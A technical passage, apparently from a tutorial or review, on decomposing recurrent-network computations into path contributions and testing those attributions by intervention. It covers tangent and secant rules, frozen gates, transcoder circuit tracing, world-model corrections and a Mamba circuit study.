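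An ISAN makes both calculations exact, but it performed worse than an LSTM in some tests. It fell behind on the larger Billion Word Benchmark, and did slightly worse when Foerster and colleagues used pairs of characters as inputs, which requires 729 matrices. In the test with pairs, an ISAN with about 1.3 million parameters had a loss of 3.55 bits per pair, compared with 3.4 for an LSTM. They suggest that dividing the parameters among so many matrices makes each matrix too small.

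### Tangent and secant decompositions

A standard recurrent network computes a weighted sum z_t = W h_(t-1) + U x_t + b and then applies a nonlinear function f, such as tanh, to each entry. One can get a sum over paths by replacing f with multiplication by a number that depends on the unit and the step.

The *tangent decomposition* uses the local slope, f′(z_t), which leaves a constant, f(z_t) − f′(z_t) z_t, at each step. The *secant decomposition* uses the ratio f(z_t)/z_t, which is the slope of the line from the origin to (z_t, f(z_t)), and leaves no constant. In both cases, a path's contribution is its input multiplied by every weight and slope along the path.

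*Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) showed that two established attribution methods have this form. Gradient × input multiplies each input by the derivative of the output with respect to that input, which amounts to using the slope. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes the output back through the network, dividing it among the units in proportion to what each contributed. One standard version of LRP is equivalent to using the ratio.

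The ratio f(z)/z works well only if f(0) = 0. For tanh, it approaches 1 near zero. A sigmoid returns 0.5 at zero, so its ratio is about 50 at z = 0.01 and grows without limit as z gets closer to zero. Ancona and colleagues found that LRP failed to give meaningful attributions for networks with sigmoid units.

The table shows the results of these methods for the network h_t = tanh(h_(t-1) + x_t) with three inputs of 0.5 and a final state of 0.847. It also includes *integrated gradients*, which averages the derivatives as all the inputs grow together from zero to their actual values.

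| Method | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tangent | 0.049 | 0.063 | 0.141 | 0.254 |
| Secant | 0.243 | 0.263 | 0.340 | 0.847 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.257 | 0.268 | 0.322 | 0.847 |
| Actual fall when the input is removed | 0.102 | 0.116 | 0.215 | 0.432 |

The tangent terms leave 0.593 of the final state in the constants, so they account for less than a third of it. The secant and integrated-gradients terms are *complete*, meaning they sum to the whole output, but the secant terms are 1.6 to 2.4 times as large as the effects of removing the inputs. No complete method could match all three effects, because the effects sum to only 0.432.

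The last step shows where the errors come from. Removing the third input lowers z_3 from 1.245 to 0.745, and the average slope of tanh over that interval is 0.429. The tangent uses the slope at the upper end, 0.283, which is too shallow. The secant uses the average slope from zero to 1.245, 0.680, which is too steep because it includes the steepest part of the curve, near zero and outside the interval.

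Both decompositions can also be complete but misstate the effect of removing an input. Suppose a tanh unit receives inputs of 2 and −2, so its output is zero. The slope and the ratio are both 1 at zero, so both methods assign contributions of 2 and −2. Removing either input changes the output by only 0.964, because tanh stays between −1 and 1.

### Correcting the tangent

The tangent estimate also depends on which run is linearized. Linearizing the run with all three inputs gives an estimated effect of 0.049 for the first input, while linearizing the run without that input, where the slopes are steeper, gives 0.175. The true effect is 0.102.

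*Attribution patching* uses the same approximation in transformers. It multiplies the change in a component's activation by the gradient to estimate the effect of replacing that activation. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) describes a case where the estimate was too high because the effect leveled off as the activation moved towards its replacement value.

One remedy is to add a curvature term, ½ δᵀHδ, to the estimate, as Zhang and Wang (2026) do in *When Attribution Patching Lies*. Here δ is the change in the activation and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the output. Computing the term takes one additional backward pass. In the tanh network, the term raises the estimated effect of removing the first input from 0.049 to 0.083. About two thirds of this correction comes from the curvature of the second and third steps, not of the first step, where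 the input enters.

Zhang and Wang found that later nonlinearities were also the main source of error in language models. The curvature of the whole network's response differed from that of the component alone by factors of 2 to 66, and the two were almost uncorrelated. Correcting with only the component's curvature gave errors above 750%, which was worse than no correction. For large changes, they divide the replacement into K smaller steps, and their bound on the remaining error falls in proportion to 1/K².

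However, the corrected estimate is no longer a sum over single paths. When an input's effect reaches a later tanh, the second-order term contains the square of that effect, which is a product of two path contributions. If several inputs change, the term also contains products of the effects of pairs of inputs. These products are second-order versions of the pair corrections in the tanh network.

### Why ReLU networks are easier, up to a boundary

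The tangent and secant decompositions are the same for a ReLU because its slope and its ratio of output to input are both 1 when z is positive and both 0 when z is negative. Neither decomposition leaves a constant term. *Not Just a Black Box* (2016) shows more generally that LRP reduces to gradient × input in piecewise-linear networks if the biases count as inputs. If the network has no biases and starts from a zero state, the input terms alone sum to the output.

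These terms can still differ from the effect of removing an input. A ReLU that receives 3 and −2 outputs 1, and the terms for its inputs are also 3 and −2. Removing the −2 raises the output by 2, which matches its term. Removing the 3 lowers the output by 1 rather than 3, because the unit switches off.

For an AL-RNN, the path sum uses the recorded on-off patterns of the run. It predicts the effect of a change exactly as long as every step keeps its symbol. For example, the network

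h_t = 0.5 h_(t-1) − max(0, h_(t-1)) + 1

takes a starting state of −4 to −1, 0.5 and 0.75. The slopes at the three steps are 0.5, 0.5 and −0.5, and their product is −0.125. The starting state therefore contributes 0.5 to the last state, and the constants contribute 0.25. The table shows what this path sum predicts for other starting states.

| Starting state | Predicted last state | True last state |
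|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0.875 | 0.875 |
| −3 | 0.625 | 0.625 |
| −1 | 0.375 | 0.625 |
| 0 | 0.250 | 0.750 |

The predictions are exact for starting states between −6 and −2. Outside that range, at least one step has a different symbol and therefore a different slope. In the last row, the starting state is zero, which removes its contribution. The final state stays the same, even though the path sum attributes two thirds of it to the starting state.

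A program can calculate this range from the same slopes. For each ReLU unit at each step, it divides the distance of the unit's input from zero by the rate at which that input responds to the change. The smallest quotient is the largest change, in either direction, that keeps every unit from crossing zero. Here the quotients are 4, 2 and 2, so the limit is 2. Each additional unit or step adds another boundary, so the range can shrink but not widen as the network or the run grows.

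### Correct states from arbitrary matrices

Gonzalez, Warrington and colleagues proved that DEER finds the correct states even if arbitrary finite matrices replace the Jacobians. The same freedom exists in a path sum. For any number a, one can write a step of a one-unit network as

h_t = a h_(t-1) + (h_t − a h_(t-1)).

The first part carries the previous state forward, and the second part is the remainder. Unrolling this equation always gives three terms that sum to the final state, as the table shows for the tanh network. The table's last two rows use a different number at each step.

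| Number used for a | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.847 |
| 1 | 0.462 | 0.283 | 0.102 |
| −5 | 11.553 | −15.279 | 4.573 |
| Local slope | 0.058 | 0.153 | 0.636 |
| Secant ratio | 0.243 | 0.263 | 0.340 |

Every row exactly decomposes the same run. The local-slope terms are larger than the tangent terms because they include the constants. So, as with DEER, reproducing the states is no evidence for the matrices. The matrices need separate support, either from the network's equations or from tests of how its state responds to changes.

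The full version of DEER does have this support, because its matrices converge to the network's true recurrent Jacobians. Ordinary backpropagation multiplies the same Jacobians to calculate gradients, so DEER produces the same tangent attributions, with the same errors, but calculates them faster.

Quasi-DEER reaches the same states using diagonal matrices, which omit every path from one unit to another. Computing path attributions therefore requires the full Jacobians at those states.

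### Freezing the gates of LSTMs and GRUs

LSTMs and GRUs are harder to decompose because they multiply quantities that all depend on the input and the state. A GRU computes

h_t = u_t ⊙ h_(t-1) + (1 − u_t) ⊙ g_t,

where ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. The *update gate* u_t determines how much of each unit's old value survives, and g_t is the candidate for its new value. If one treats the gates as constants, fixed at the values they took in the run, the old state passes through each step linearly.

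Du, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Attribution of Recurrent Neural Network Predictions via Additive Decomposition*, used this to divide a classification among the words of a text. The contribution of word t is the readout applied to

(h_t − u_t ⊙ h_(t-1)) ⊙ u_(t+1) ⊙ ... ⊙ u_T.

The first factor is what the network added to the state at step t, and the gates that follow give the fraction of it that remains at the end. Setting every gate to 1 would credit each word with the change in the state at its step. Du and colleagues reject this because it assumes that the network never discards earlier information.

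An LSTM does not quite fit the formula because it applies a tanh between its memory cell and its state. Du and colleagues approximate it by replacing u_t with f_t ⊙ o_t / o_(t-1), where f_t is the forget gate and o_t is the output gate. The contributions sum exactly to the output whatever numbers replace u_t, so the quality of the approximation affects only how credit is divided.

The method credits everything written at step t to word t, although g_t also depends on the previous state. In "not bad", the term for "bad" therefore includes the effect of "not" on how the network processed "bad". Du and colleagues also calculate scores for phrases, but a phrase's score is the sum of its words' scores, so it does not isolate this interaction.

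Attributions computed with frozen gates also omit a word's effect on the gates, which is one of the main ways a word can act. Suppose one word stores a value of 0.8 in a GRU unit, and the next word sets the unit's gate to 0.1 and its candidate to zero, leaving a value of 0.08. The first word's contribution is 0.08 and the second word's is zero. But if the gate would otherwise have stayed fully open, the second word caused the unit to lose 0.72.

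### Dividing credit for a product

No rule for dividing credit between the factors of a product is clearly right. If a gate of 3 multiplies a value of 4, freezing the gate gives all 12 units of credit to the value, and freezing the value gives them all to the gate. Gradient × input gives 12 to each. These credits are correct removal effects, since setting either factor to zero lowers the output by 12, but they are not complete, because they sum to twice the output.

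A fourth option, the *half rule*, gives 6 to each factor. *RelP* (Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) uses it for the multiplicative gates in transformers and uses a secant rule for the activation functions. For example, the GELU multiplies z by a number Φ(z) between 0 and 1, and the secant rule treats Φ(z) as a constant.

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) uses rules of the same kind and notes that each one preserves the forward value while changing the gradient. The outputs therefore cannot show which rule is best. Jafari and colleagues compared their scores with the measured effects of replacing activations. For the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, the correlation was 0.956 for their scores and 0.006 for ordinary gradients. A secant rule can therefore be a much better guide than a tangent rule in a particular network, although completeness does not guarantee this.

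### The same method in transformers

*Circuit tracing* is the most developed use of frozen linear maps. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) train a *transcoder*, a network that imitates a transformer's MLP layers using many features, only a few of which are active at once. For a given prompt, they add the transcoder's errors back as constants and freeze the attention patterns and normalization denominators. The resulting model has exactly the same activations and output on that prompt as the original.

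The direct effect of one feature on another is then a number,

edge = activation of the source feature × total weight of the linear paths to the target.

A feature's incoming edges sum to its value before the activation function. That function still has a threshold, so a large enough change can switch features on or off, as happens at a region boundary in an AL-RNN.

Researchers have since applied the approach to other models. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) traced circuits in Qwen-3 models with up to 14 billion parameters. For example, when given "Someone who handles financial records is", the largest model had active features for "accountant" that led it to choose "an" over "a". Hanna and Ameisen describe the edge values as exact, conditional on the attention patterns and normalization denominators. In *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models*, Yang,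 Xiong and colleagues (2026) used a similar setup for Gemma-3-4B, which processes images as well as text.

Golden (2025), in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, freezes the nonlinear parts of the original model instead of using a transcoder. This gives one matrix for each input token, and the products of these matrices with the token vectors sum to the output vector. The relative error was about one in a million for models from several families. The ordinary Jacobian did not reproduce the output, just as the tangent terms do not sum to the final state of the tanh network. However, Golden's matrices are valid only for the exact input that produced them, and can be extremely different even for nearby inputs.

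Ameisen and colleagues similarly note that their frozen model could match every activation of the original model and still use a different mechanism. They therefore treat the graph as a source of hypotheses, which they test by changing features in the original model.

### What the frozen quantities leave out

Freezing can omit part of an input's effect, as it does in normalization. Dividing the vector (3, 4) by its length, 5, gives (0.6, 0.8). If the 5 is frozen, the second input contributes nothing to the first output. But removing the second input changes the vector to (3, 0) and raises the first output from 0.6 to 1, so the second input's true effect is −0.4. The tangent decomposition includes the change in length and gives the second input −0.384, which is close to the true effect. However, it also gives the first input +0.384, so the two terms sum to zero instead of the actual output,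 0.6.

When attention is frozen, the graph may omit the most important part of the computation. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later repeats "Aunt", after which the model predicts "Sally". The graph traces the prediction to the earlier word "Sally" but does not show why the model attended to that word, which is how the model found the right name.

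*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) addressed this by decomposing the attention scores as well. Before the softmax, a score is the product of a linear function of the attending position and a linear function of the attended one, so it is a sum over pairs of features, one from each position. In the "Aunt Sally" example, some of the largest terms involved a feature at "Sally" for the name of an aunt or uncle. The decomposition still does not fully explain the attention pattern, because the softmax makes each position's share depend on the scores of all the others.

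A recurrent network allows a simpler version of this analysis. The update gate of a GRU applies a sigmoid to a weighted sum of the current word and the previous state. The previous state splits into contributions from earlier words, so the weighted sum does too. These contributions show which words pushed the gate towards open or closed, although the sigmoid means the gate's final value can't be divided exactly among them.

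The same approach can explain a symbol in an AL-RNN. In the example that starts at −4, the state after two steps is 0.5. Because this is positive, the unit is on and the last step has a slope of −0.5. The starting state contributes −1 to this value and the constants contribute 1.5, so the unit is on because the constants outweigh the starting state. This explanation takes the first two symbols as given, so a full account requires repeating the analysis for each earlier step.

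### Counting and grouping the paths

There are too many paths to examine one by one. In a network with N fully connected units, N^(T−s) paths lead from an input at step s to a given unit at step T, because a path can pass through any of the N units at each step from s to T − 1. With 100 units and ten steps, the first input alone has 10^18 paths to a given unit at the last step. In a sentiment classifier of the same size, a 175-word review would have about 10^348.

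The sum over all paths from an input is much easier to calculate. One backward pass through ten steps takes about 100,000 multiplications and gives the total contribution of every input. The same pass can give the total for all paths through a particular unit at a particular step. These totals summarize 10^18 paths in 1,000 numbers, one for each unit at each step, but they do not show which units pass information to which others.

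Kamath and colleagues faced a similar problem with attention heads, because the number of paths between two features grows exponentially with the number of layers between them. They placed features at every layer and calculated effects only between neighboring layers. We could similarly place checkpoints every few steps in a recurrent network and combine the paths between two checkpoints into one matrix.

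Paths in an AL-RNN can be usefully grouped by whether they ever leave a ReLU unit through W, because only the ReLU units' columns of W depend on the symbol. A carries a unit's value forward within that unit, while W sends it to other units. A path that never leaves a ReLU unit through W therefore multiplies its input by the same factor in every run. A change of region can open or close only the other paths. With two ReLU units out of 20, this grouping separates the part of the explanation that holds for all inputs from the part that needs checking for each one.

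Changing the coordinates of the state can also make paths simpler. Foerster and colleagues trained a 35-unit ISAN to track the nesting depth of two kinds of brackets. In suitable coordinates, only 24 dimensions had a noticeable effect. The network stored each depth as the position of a single 1, which an opening bracket moved along by one place. Changing coordinates alters every path between units but leaves each input's contribution to the output the same, so the paths in an ISAN depend on an arbitrary choice of coordinates.

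What remains may still need pruning. Ameisen and colleagues first estimate how much each feature influences the output through paths of any length. They take the absolute values of the edges and scale them so that those entering each feature sum to 1. If A is the resulting matrix, the total strength of all paths is

A + A² + A³ + ... = (I − A)⁻¹ − I,

so a single matrix inversion replaces the list of paths. They then keep the most influential features and edges. The table shows the results for one prompt, which asked for an acronym. The completeness score here measures how much of the input to important features comes from other features in the graph, as opposed to unexplained errors.

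| Pruning threshold | Features and other nodes kept | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.90 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.80 | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.70 | 27 | 0.58 |

Yang and colleagues use a simpler rule and delete every edge whose absolute value is below a threshold. Applied to single paths, this rule could delete 10,000 paths that contribute 0.0001 each and total 1. It could also keep two paths that contribute 5 and −4.9, because both have large absolute values even though they nearly cancel. Grouping paths before pruning reduces both risks if the paths in a group would change together under the intervention of interest.

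## Testing path attributions by intervention

A path attribution helps explain a network only if it predicts what happens when someone changes part of the computation. Researchers can test this by changing a state or an input, predicting the effect from the linear maps, and comparing the prediction with a new run of the original network. Reproducing a run is no evidence that the attribution can predict such effects, because many different sets of matrices reproduce the same states. In recent tests, linear maps computed along a trajectory tracked the effect of a change over ten or more steps, but a single linear map sometimes predicted the output less accurately than assuming the change had no effect.

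### A test procedure

The procedure has five steps:

1. Fix the claim. Name the network, the inputs, the paths, the output they are supposed to affect, and the accuracy that will count as success.
2. Choose the intervention and its size. One can add a vector to the state, replace a unit's value with its value from another run, or change an input.
3. Predict the change in the output by multiplying the intervention by the matrices along the paths in question.
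4. Run the original network with and without the intervention, and do not correct its state afterwards. A co-trained network is no substitute, because its mechanism may differ.
5. Report the error separately for each size and each delay, and record whether any ReLU unit switched or how far any gate moved.

A convenient measure of error is

E = |true change − predicted change| / |true change|.

Predicting no change at all gives E = 1, so a useful linear model has to do clearly better than that.

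With three inputs of 0.5, the network h_t = tanh(h_(t-1) + x_t) has local slopes of 0.445 and 0.283 at the second and third steps. A change to the first state should therefore change the third by 0.126 times as much. The table compares this prediction with new runs of the network.

| Change to first state | Predicted change in third state | True change | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.01 | −0.00126 | −0.00127 | 1% |
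| −0.1 | −0.0126 | −0.0141 | 11% |
| −0.462 (set to zero) | −0.058 | −0.102 | 43% |
| −1 | −0.126 | −0.415 | 70% |

For small changes, the error grows in proportion to the size of the change. It also grows with delay. Setting the first state to zero gives an error of 27% at the second state and 43% at the third. A single average over all sizes and delays would hide both patterns. In an AL-RNN, the error is zero until some unit changes its symbol, so runs with and without a changed symbol belong in separate rows.

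Changing a unit's state tests the combined contribution of all paths that leave it. If one path contributes 3 and another −2.8, the output changes by only 0.2, which doesn't confirm either contribution. To test a single connection, the experimenter passes the changed value to just one other unit, while the rest receive the original value. Repeating this at each later step tests one path through time. In a nonlinear network, the effects of paths tested one by one may not add up to the effect of changing the state for all paths at once.

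The claim has to come first because someone who tries many candidates and reports the best one tends to overstate how good it is. He, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, using claims that a few attention heads carry the answer to a task in six small language models. They set the required success rate half a percentage point above what the best set of heads could reach, so every claim was false. When they scored all candidates on the same 100 prompts, they still accepted the claim 38% of the time, and using 2,000 prompts only reduced this to 16%.

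They then audited seven larger language models. They wrote down the claims, the candidate sets and the expected number of interventions before each audit, and tested the claims on fresh prompts. Of the 223 claims, 220 passed a test with a 5% limit on false acceptance. The number of interventions fell within the predicted range for 89% of these. This number grows with the inverse square of the gap between the true success rate and the required one, so halving the gap roughly quadruples it.

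### Controls

A *random-direction control* adds a vector of the same size in a random direction. In a state with hundreds of dimensions, most random directions have little effect on any particular output. If the chosen direction has no more effect than random ones, the attribution has not identified anything special, even if the linear model predicts the small effect correctly.

A *shuffled-Jacobian control* keeps the intervention but multiplies the matrices in the wrong order or takes them from another run. In a one-unit network the order makes no difference, so the matrices have to come from another run. In a run where the tanh network receives zeros instead of 0.5, every slope is 1, so the predicted effect of lowering the first state by 0.1 is −0.1, about seven times the true effect of −0.014.

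If shuffled matrices predict as well as the real ones, linearizing around this particular run has not improved the predictions. The network may be so close to linear that one fixed matrix would predict just as well. Or the test may be too easy, for example because disturbances fade so fast that every model correctly predicts almost no effect.

### Following a correction through a world model

In *Compact but Moving*, Chen and Liu (2026) tested linear transport in a recurrent world model, a network that predicts how its surroundings will change. The simulated world contains two discs that bounce off each other and off the walls of a square arena. The model uses GRU cells and has a state of 192 numbers. It receives five frames, misses the next two, receives one more, and then predicts 12 further steps without new observations.

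At the start of those 12 steps, Chen and Liu added one correction to the state to make the model continue as if a disc had been moving at a different velocity. The correction combined four fixed directions, which they had found for each trained model by comparing its states with and without an edited velocity. They used a fitted affine map to compute the amount of each direction from the requested edit and the discs' current positions and velocities.

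They ran the model with and without the correction and recorded the difference between the two states at each step. They also multiplied the four directions by the recurrent Jacobians of the uncorrected run, which gave four transported directions for every step. The table shows the share of this difference's squared length that lay in the original directions and in the transported directions. The ranges cover three trained models.

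| Directions | After 1 step | After 12 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Original four | 0.8–13.7% | 1.4–10.6% |
| Transported by the Jacobians | 86.9–97.4% | 87.8–98.3% |

Four random directions out of 192 would contain about 2% of the difference on average. The correction therefore left its entry subspace almost immediately, and the Jacobians showed which directions it moved into. Results were similar in nine other models, where the transported directions contained 91–99% of the difference.

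These percentages do not measure the accuracy of the predicted correction. If the prediction is 1 along some direction and the true difference is −3 along it, that direction contains 100% of the difference, but the prediction has the wrong sign and size. The percentages could also be high because the dynamics squeeze every disturbance into the same few directions. In that case, four random directions transported by the same Jacobians might contain nearly as much of the difference. Chen and Liu's controls do not rule this out, because they varied the correction and not the Jacobians or the starting directions.

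A second test used the predicted correction itself. After a chosen number of steps, Chen and Liu took the uncorrected state, added the correction predicted by the Jacobians, and let the model run on from there. They compared the resulting future with the one the model predicts when it observes the edited velocity directly, and computed

recovery = (error without correction − error after restart) / (error without correction − error with the original correction).

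If the three errors are, in order, 1.0, 0.3 and 0.2, the recovery is 0.7/0.8, or about 0.88. Chen and Liu tested the nine models separately on scenes with no later contact and on scenes where the edit changed a later contact. The 18 median recoveries ranged from 0.74 to 1.03, and 17 were above 0.85.

The three controls were a correction with its sign flipped, a correction for the wrong disc, and an equally large but wrong combination of the same four directions. In 16 of the 18 cases, the results met every requirement, including those for the controls. A high recovery alone does not prove a specific effect, since the other two cases had recoveries of 1.03 and 0.97 but failed requirements on the controls and on how often the correction made a measurable difference.

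The result also held in three LSTMs with about the same number of parameters. The correction needed only six of the 384 dimensions in the combined hidden and cell states. The transported directions contained 94–99.7% of the difference, and recovery was 0.89–0.99. This test was easier in one respect, because Chen and Liu computed the starting correction from the counterfactual state instead of predicting it from the requested edit.

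### Why one linear map fails at full size

Chen and Liu also tested a single linear map from the state to the model's outputs over the next eight steps. They first changed the state in 52 directions, each time by a tenth the size of the full correction. The map ranked the effects of these changes almost perfectly, with rank correlations above 0.999. Part of the ranking was easy because some directions had been chosen for their large or negligible effects, and a ranking does not test whether the map predicted the sizes of the effects correctly.

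For the full correction, they linearized around the uncorrected state and measured the error E. The table gives the medians.

| Model | No later contact | Edit changes a contact |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.42 | 1.16 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.85 |
| 3 | 0.19 | 0.62 |

In the worst case, predicting no effect at all would have been more accurate.

This is compatible with the successful restarts because the linear maps there only supplied a state, from which the nonlinear model computed the rest of the future, including any collisions. In the full-size test, one linear map had to predict all eight steps of output. A slight change of course can determine whether two discs collide, and the errors were about three times as large in scenes where the edit changed a contact. The two tests also used different trained models, so their numbers are not directly comparable.

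The size of the intervention explains much of the remaining difference. If the error shrinks in proportion to the intervention, as it does in the tanh network, an error of 0.42 at full size falls to about 0.04 at a tenth of that size.

None of these tests identifies a circuit. The four directions mix many units, and the product of the Jacobians sums the contributions of every path from the corrected state to a later one. The results support the total but don't show which units carried the correction or whether the value attributed to any single path is correct.

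### Averaging the Jacobian along the intervention

A linear prediction can be corrected by applying the intervention gradually. If G(h) is the output that follows from state h, and δ is the full change to the state, then

G(h + δ) − G(h) = ∫₀¹ J(h + γδ) δ dγ,

where J is the Jacobian of G and γ runs from no change to the full change. This is the same idea as integrated gradients, applied to a state instead of the inputs.

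In the tanh network, the intervention moves the first state from 0.462 to 0. The product of the two later slopes is 0.126 at the start, 0.211 halfway and 0.350 at the end. Simpson's rule, which gives the middle value four times the weight of each of the others, produces an average of 0.220. Multiplying this by −0.462 gives −0.102, which matches the true change.

Chen and Liu used 33 points between the uncorrected and corrected states and reproduced the change in the outputs to within a few millionths. They treat this agreement as a check on their numerical methods, because the formula is exact for any smooth network. The average has to include the points in between, because in their models the linear map at the halfway point differed from the mean of the two end maps by 8–52% of the distance between them.

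The averaged Jacobian is useful for dividing a known effect among paths. Averaging each path's product over the same points gives contributions that sum to the true change. However, the division depends on taking a straight line between the two states, just as the contributions of separate inputs depend on the order in which one switches them on. Using the averaged Jacobian to predict the effect saves no computation, since running the network once from the corrected state gives the answer directly.

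### Memories that differ in size instead of direction

Path attributions are easiest to interpret when each remembered item has its own direction in the state. Some networks don't store items this way, as Csordás, Potts and colleagues (2024) found in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*. They trained GRUs to read up to nine symbols from a set of 30 and then repeat them in order. They froze each trained network and looked for ways to replace one remembered symbol with another. The table shows how often the network then produced the intended sequence.

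| Assumed form of the memory | 48 units | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A separate subspace for each position | 0% | 0% | 1% | 18% | 91% | 100% |
| A separate subspace for each pair of neighboring symbols | 1% | 1% | 54% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| The same directions at a different size for each position | 83% | 87% | 89% | 91% | 95% | 94% |

The smallest networks represented each symbol's position in the sequence by the size of its vector. Suppose the symbols A and B correspond to the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the network stores the first symbol at size 1 and the second at size 0.1. It then stores "A, B" as (1, 0.1) and "B, A" as (0.1, 1), so no single direction always holds the second symbol. The network outputs the symbol with the largest entry, receives that symbol back as its next input, and subtracts it, which leaves the next symbol with the largest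 entry.

A claim that a certain direction stores the second symbol will fail in such a network. A sum over paths is less vulnerable, because the state is still roughly a sum with one term per symbol. The terms share directions but differ in size. Csordás and colleagues' successful intervention adds the vector difference between the new and old symbols, scaled for the position. When they prevented the scale from decaying exponentially with position, the success rate fell to 21%.

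The main difficulty is that an intervention can change which entry is largest. Adding 0.5 to the second entry of (1, 0.1) leaves A as the first output, but adding 1 changes it to B, and the network then subtracts the wrong symbol. The attribution should therefore cover only changes too small to alter which entry is largest. For larger changes, the experimenter can patch in the whole state from a run on the edited sequence, which requires no assumption about how the network stores its memory.

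The table also shows that a successful intervention does not establish which code a network uses. At 1,024 units, replacing a subspace works every time, but changing symbols by size also works 94% of the time. Csordás and colleagues suggest that scaling can imitate what the larger networks do because the gates close in sequence in all the networks. They found networks that rely only on size at 48 and 64 units, on one synthetic task, and it is unclear how common such memories are elsewhere.

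### Different circuits for the same behavior

Networks that behave identically may depend on different units. He and colleagues trained 30 GRUs, each with six hidden units, to report after every bit whether a six-bit sequence had so far contained an odd number of ones, and all 30 were perfectly accurate. To find which units carried the odd-or-even information, they ran each network on two three-bit beginnings, copied some units' values from the second run into the first, and continued the first run with a three-bit ending. The intervention succeeded if the final answer was correct for the second beginning followed by that ending. They calculated the success rate for every possible set of units over all 512 combinations of two beginnings and an ending.

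The smallest set with a success rate above 90% had two units in 10 of the networks, three in 19 and four in one, so the networks do not share a single "parity circuit". A path attribution computed from one network's weights can still be correct, as long as the claim specifies the network and not just the task.

A single network can also have several sufficient sets. At one point between two saved training stages of one GRU, three different sets of at most three units passed, with success rates of 94.0%, 93.2% and 90.2%. Showing that a sufficient set of paths is the only one therefore requires testing all the alternatives. In He and colleagues' language models, ruling out every pair of attention heads took between 110,000 and 330,000 interventions, whereas confirming that some small set was sufficient took at most about 45,000.

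The size of the smallest sufficient set also depends on the 90% threshold. Between the same two stages, it dropped from four units to three when the success rate of one three-unit set crossed the threshold, while the network's accuracy stayed at 100%. Reporting the success rates of all the leading candidates keeps this gradual change from looking like a change of mechanism.

### When products of Jacobians explode

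In a chaotic network, a linear prediction is useful for only a few steps. In the one-unit network with slopes of 1.8 and −1.8, a change ten times smaller takes only four more steps to grow as large as the states, because 1.8⁴ is about 10. Averaging the Jacobian doesn't help either, because after 30 steps the derivative has a magnitude of over 45 million and changes sign repeatedly between nearby starting states, so the average would need an enormous number of points.

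However, a large Jacobian at one step doesn't mean that the product of the Jacobians over many steps is large. Krishna, Singh and colleagues studied two models in *When Recursive Models Finish Computing* (2026). Both solve Sudoku puzzles by repeatedly applying the same update to a state of about 100,000 numbers, but one uses attention and the other uses only MLP layers. The table describes how small changes to the state behave once the model has solved the puzzle.

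| Measurement | Attention model | MLP model |
|---|---|---|
| Largest possible growth in one step | about 27-fold | about 6.5-fold |
| Growth along the state's own direction of motion | 0.25–0.31 | 0.47 |
| Size after 16 steps of a change in the most amplified direction | 0.10 of original | 1.91 times original |

In the attention model, the change shrank to a tenth of its original size over 16 steps, whereas growth of 27-fold at every step would have multiplied it by about 10²³. It shrank because the first step turned it away from the direction that the next step amplifies most. The MLP model preserved more of the change. In states where the model had not yet solved the puzzle, even changes in random directions grew until they were as large as the state. The relevant growth for a path attribution is therefore that of the particular change over the particular delay, which one can measure by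 running the network.

The squared overlap between the state's direction of motion and the most amplified direction was only about 0.00004, but this was four times the overlap for a random direction, so the model does not avoid the amplified direction. Unlike GRUs and LSTMs, these models receive the same puzzle at every step, so the numbers may not carry over to networks that read a sequence.

For long delays in an unstable network, the experimenter can patch in the true changed state every few steps and test the linear prediction over each short segment. This shows where the prediction fails, but it doesn't validate the product over the whole run, because each patch erases the accumulated error, as the one-step test did for the sentiment LSTM.

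### Circuit discovery in Mamba

*Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (Ensign and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) used patching and attribution to recover part of a circuit in a recurrent language model whose update is linear in its state. The model was a 48-layer Mamba with 370 million parameters. Each text introduced three people and then described two of them giving something away. The model had to name the third as the recipient. For example, if Isaac, Lucas and Lauren visit an office and Lauren and Isaac hand over a necklace, the answer is "Lucas". The model chose the right name about 96% of the time.

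Each layer of Mamba updates its state by

h_t = A_t ⊙ h_(t-1) + B_t x_t,

where x_t is the layer's input and determines A_t and B_t. The inputs to a layer come from the layers below it, so changing the layer's state leaves its later A_t and B_t as they were. The effect of such a change on the layer's own output is therefore exactly linear, whatever its size. In a GRU, the same intervention would also change the later gates.

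Ensign and Garriga-Alonso replaced the inputs of one layer at a time, at one position in the text, with values from a run on different names. Layers 0 and 39 had the largest effects. They then looked for the smallest sets of layers that had to move information between positions. Every set included layer 39, but only 18% included layer 0. Within layer 39, a short convolution moved each name to the position after it, and the recurrent state carried the names from there to the end of the text.

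They also changed the model's answer by editing the inputs to layer 39's recurrence. For each name, they averaged these inputs over many texts, then subtracted the average for one name and added the average for another. This produced the intended name more than 95% of the time. The averages were interchangeable among the first three names in the text, but much less so between those and the two repeated names. The intervention changes x_t, and therefore A_t and B_t, so the linearity of the update does not guarantee its success.

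To find the connections between layers, they used *edge attribution patching*, which applies attribution patching to the signal one layer sends to another. They averaged the gradients over several partial replacements, kept the fewest connections that preserved 85% accuracy, and then pruned further by patching the remaining connections one at a time. The final circuit was 88% accurate on new texts. They used the attribution scores only to select candidate connections, and tested whether the circuit worked by running the patched model.

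The analysis did not show what the layers before layer 39 do with the names or how the later layers turn the stored answer into a prediction. It also covered only one task and connected whole layers rather than individual units across time steps. Patching works the same way in a tanh network or a GRU, but the attribution scores would also have to be accurate through a nonlinear update at every step between the name and the answer.
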